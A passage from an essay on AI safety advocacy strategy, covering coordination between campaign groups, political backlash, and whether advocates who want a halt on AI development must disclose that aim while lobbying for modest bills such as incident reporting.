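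Many independent groups could make the same demand, which would provide the unity Segerie wants and most of the variety Leicht wants. Each group could succeed with its own audience even if the others failed with theirs. But if the shared demand turned out to be useless, none of their successes would help. Segerie thinks agreeing on a demand may matter more than which one it is. That is plausible for a first step that governments can revise, but much less plausible for a treaty that would be hard to change.

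One group can also lower another's chances. Suppose one group has a 60% chance of passing an audit law, and a second group starts a campaign for a halt with a 5% chance of success. If the two efforts do not affect each other, the chance that at least one succeeds rises to 62%. If the campaign cuts the audit law's chance to 50%, that chance falls to 52.5%. The campaign may still be worthwhile if a halt is worth far more than an audit law, but the first group's staff have good reason to complain.

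Even a mild demand can do political damage. In a discussion with Green-Lowe, one commenter argued that safety advocates had made Republicans hostile to their cause simply by working with the Biden administration, although they had asked only for mild, technical measures. Green-Lowe thought the hostility was weak and would pass. But he agreed that pushing for an executive order backed by one party had been careless, and he would have insisted on sponsors from both.

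People whom no group controls can still harm a movement. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* discusses an attack on a chief executive that safety groups condemned and some opponents of AI celebrated. It argues that such violence may have been a foreseeable result of warning about extinction before building a broad coalition that could turn people's fear and anger into political action. One attack is weak evidence for this, since coalitions with mass membership have also had violent supporters. Still, the attack gives groups that warn the public a reason to offer frightened people lawful ways to act.

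### Candour about the stricter aim

An advocate who wants a halt may spend the year on an incident-reporting bill. Whether the advocate must tell the bill's sponsor that they want a halt is partly a moral question. Alfour says many people consider it dishonest to believe in the risk of extinction and work on AI policy without making that belief abundantly clear.

Alfour blames a desire to look respectable. An investor who fears extinction can put money into Anthropic, an engineer can join a company's safety team or a testing organisation, and a policy specialist can join a think tank that hardly ever mentions extinction to politicians. He grants that each choice is defensible, but argues that together they have left the public and politicians uninformed for ten years while the companies got a head start. He calls this pattern "the Spectre" and says it is powerful because it feels like professionalism.

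Segerie offers some evidence from his own work at CeSIA, which removed the page about risks from its website to look more institutional. He now considers this a mistake. About ten organisations, most of which had signed a call for red lines, wrote a joint submission to an international consultation that named no specific risk, not even cyberattacks. They hoped to gain access to officials and feared that officials who disagreed with any listed risk would stop reading. CeSIA hesitated for two weeks, then declined to sign and sent its own submission.

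He found that only about ten of the 1,534 submissions to the UN consultation described a threat to humanity's existence or control of its future, and he sees this as a sign of self-censorship. Some organisations may have censored themselves, but most probably work on other subjects and wrote what they believed.

Critics of Alfour reply that people can choose different work without hiding anything. Someone who fears extinction may honestly think that better tests or a stronger government institute will reduce the risk more than a campaign for a moratorium. Another reply is that an audience doesn't need to hear everything. A staffer with 20 minutes for a whistleblower bill needs to know what it does and what it costs, and she can judge both without a view on extinction. Segerie himself thinks bluntness is sometimes unnecessary in a first meeting if the proposal makes sense without it.

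These replies work for silence and emphasis but not for deception. Silence means leaving a subject out, as when an advocate for the reporting bill never mentions a halt. Emphasis means choosing, from reasons the advocate really holds, the ones that matter most to the listener, as when an advocate who worries more about extinction talks about attacks on hospitals. Deception means trying to give the listener a false belief, as when an advocate tells the sponsor that the bill is all the group wants when it wants more.

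Green-Lowe criticises AI safety organisations that present themselves as ordinary think tanks covering many subjects, which can deceive people even if every statement is true. He thinks this approach fails because politicians who believe the presentation have no special reason to call the group in an AI emergency, and those who see through it have no reason to trust the group.

ControlAI's past campaign against deepfakes shows how hard it is to judge motives from outside. A commenter on Alfour's article called the campaign misleading and guessed that the staff had really wanted to slow AI down. Alfour denied that it was misleading and defended its warnings about fraud and non-consensual sexual images. If the staff believed that deepfakes did serious harm, they were choosing which of their concerns to emphasise, but if they had thought the harm trivial, the campaign would have been deceptive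 even if every fact in it was accurate.

Advocates will find it harder to justify keeping quiet about a stricter aim when that aim is their reason for supporting a modest bill. Some advocates, for example, want a reporting duty mainly because they expect it to lead to licensing. A legislator who opposes licensing would want to know that they expect her vote to have this effect. An advocate who would want the reporting duty even if nothing followed from it has less to disclose.

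An advocate may therefore support a modest bill without raising the stricter aim at every meeting. But the organisation should state that aim publicly, and its staff should answer truthfully when asked and not claim that the bill is enough. Admitting the bill's limits may lose it little support, since admitting the nudge's limits hardly reduced support for the nudge in the carbon-tax experiments.

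Openness has practical advantages as well. Segerie points out that officials who adopt a recommendation without understanding the reason for it cannot defend it when it becomes inconvenient. But openness can also limit access, since purely campaigning groups often cannot get into technical and diplomatic meetings. An organisation that needs to attend those meetings can invite blunter speakers to its own events. One group did this at a series of AI summits, where officials heard a researcher argue that doom was 99.999% likely. Some were shaken, according to Segerie. The host is still being honest if it does not pretend to reject a view it shares.

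Hiding the aim helps only if legislators are unlikely to find out. Suppose concealment raises the chance of winning a legislator's support from 30% to 35%, but the chance falls to 10% if she discovers the truth. Concealment then lowers the overall chance of support if the chance of discovery is above 20%. For an organisation whose leaders have signed a public call for a halt, the chance of discovery is close to 100%, because her staff can look up the signatures before the meeting.
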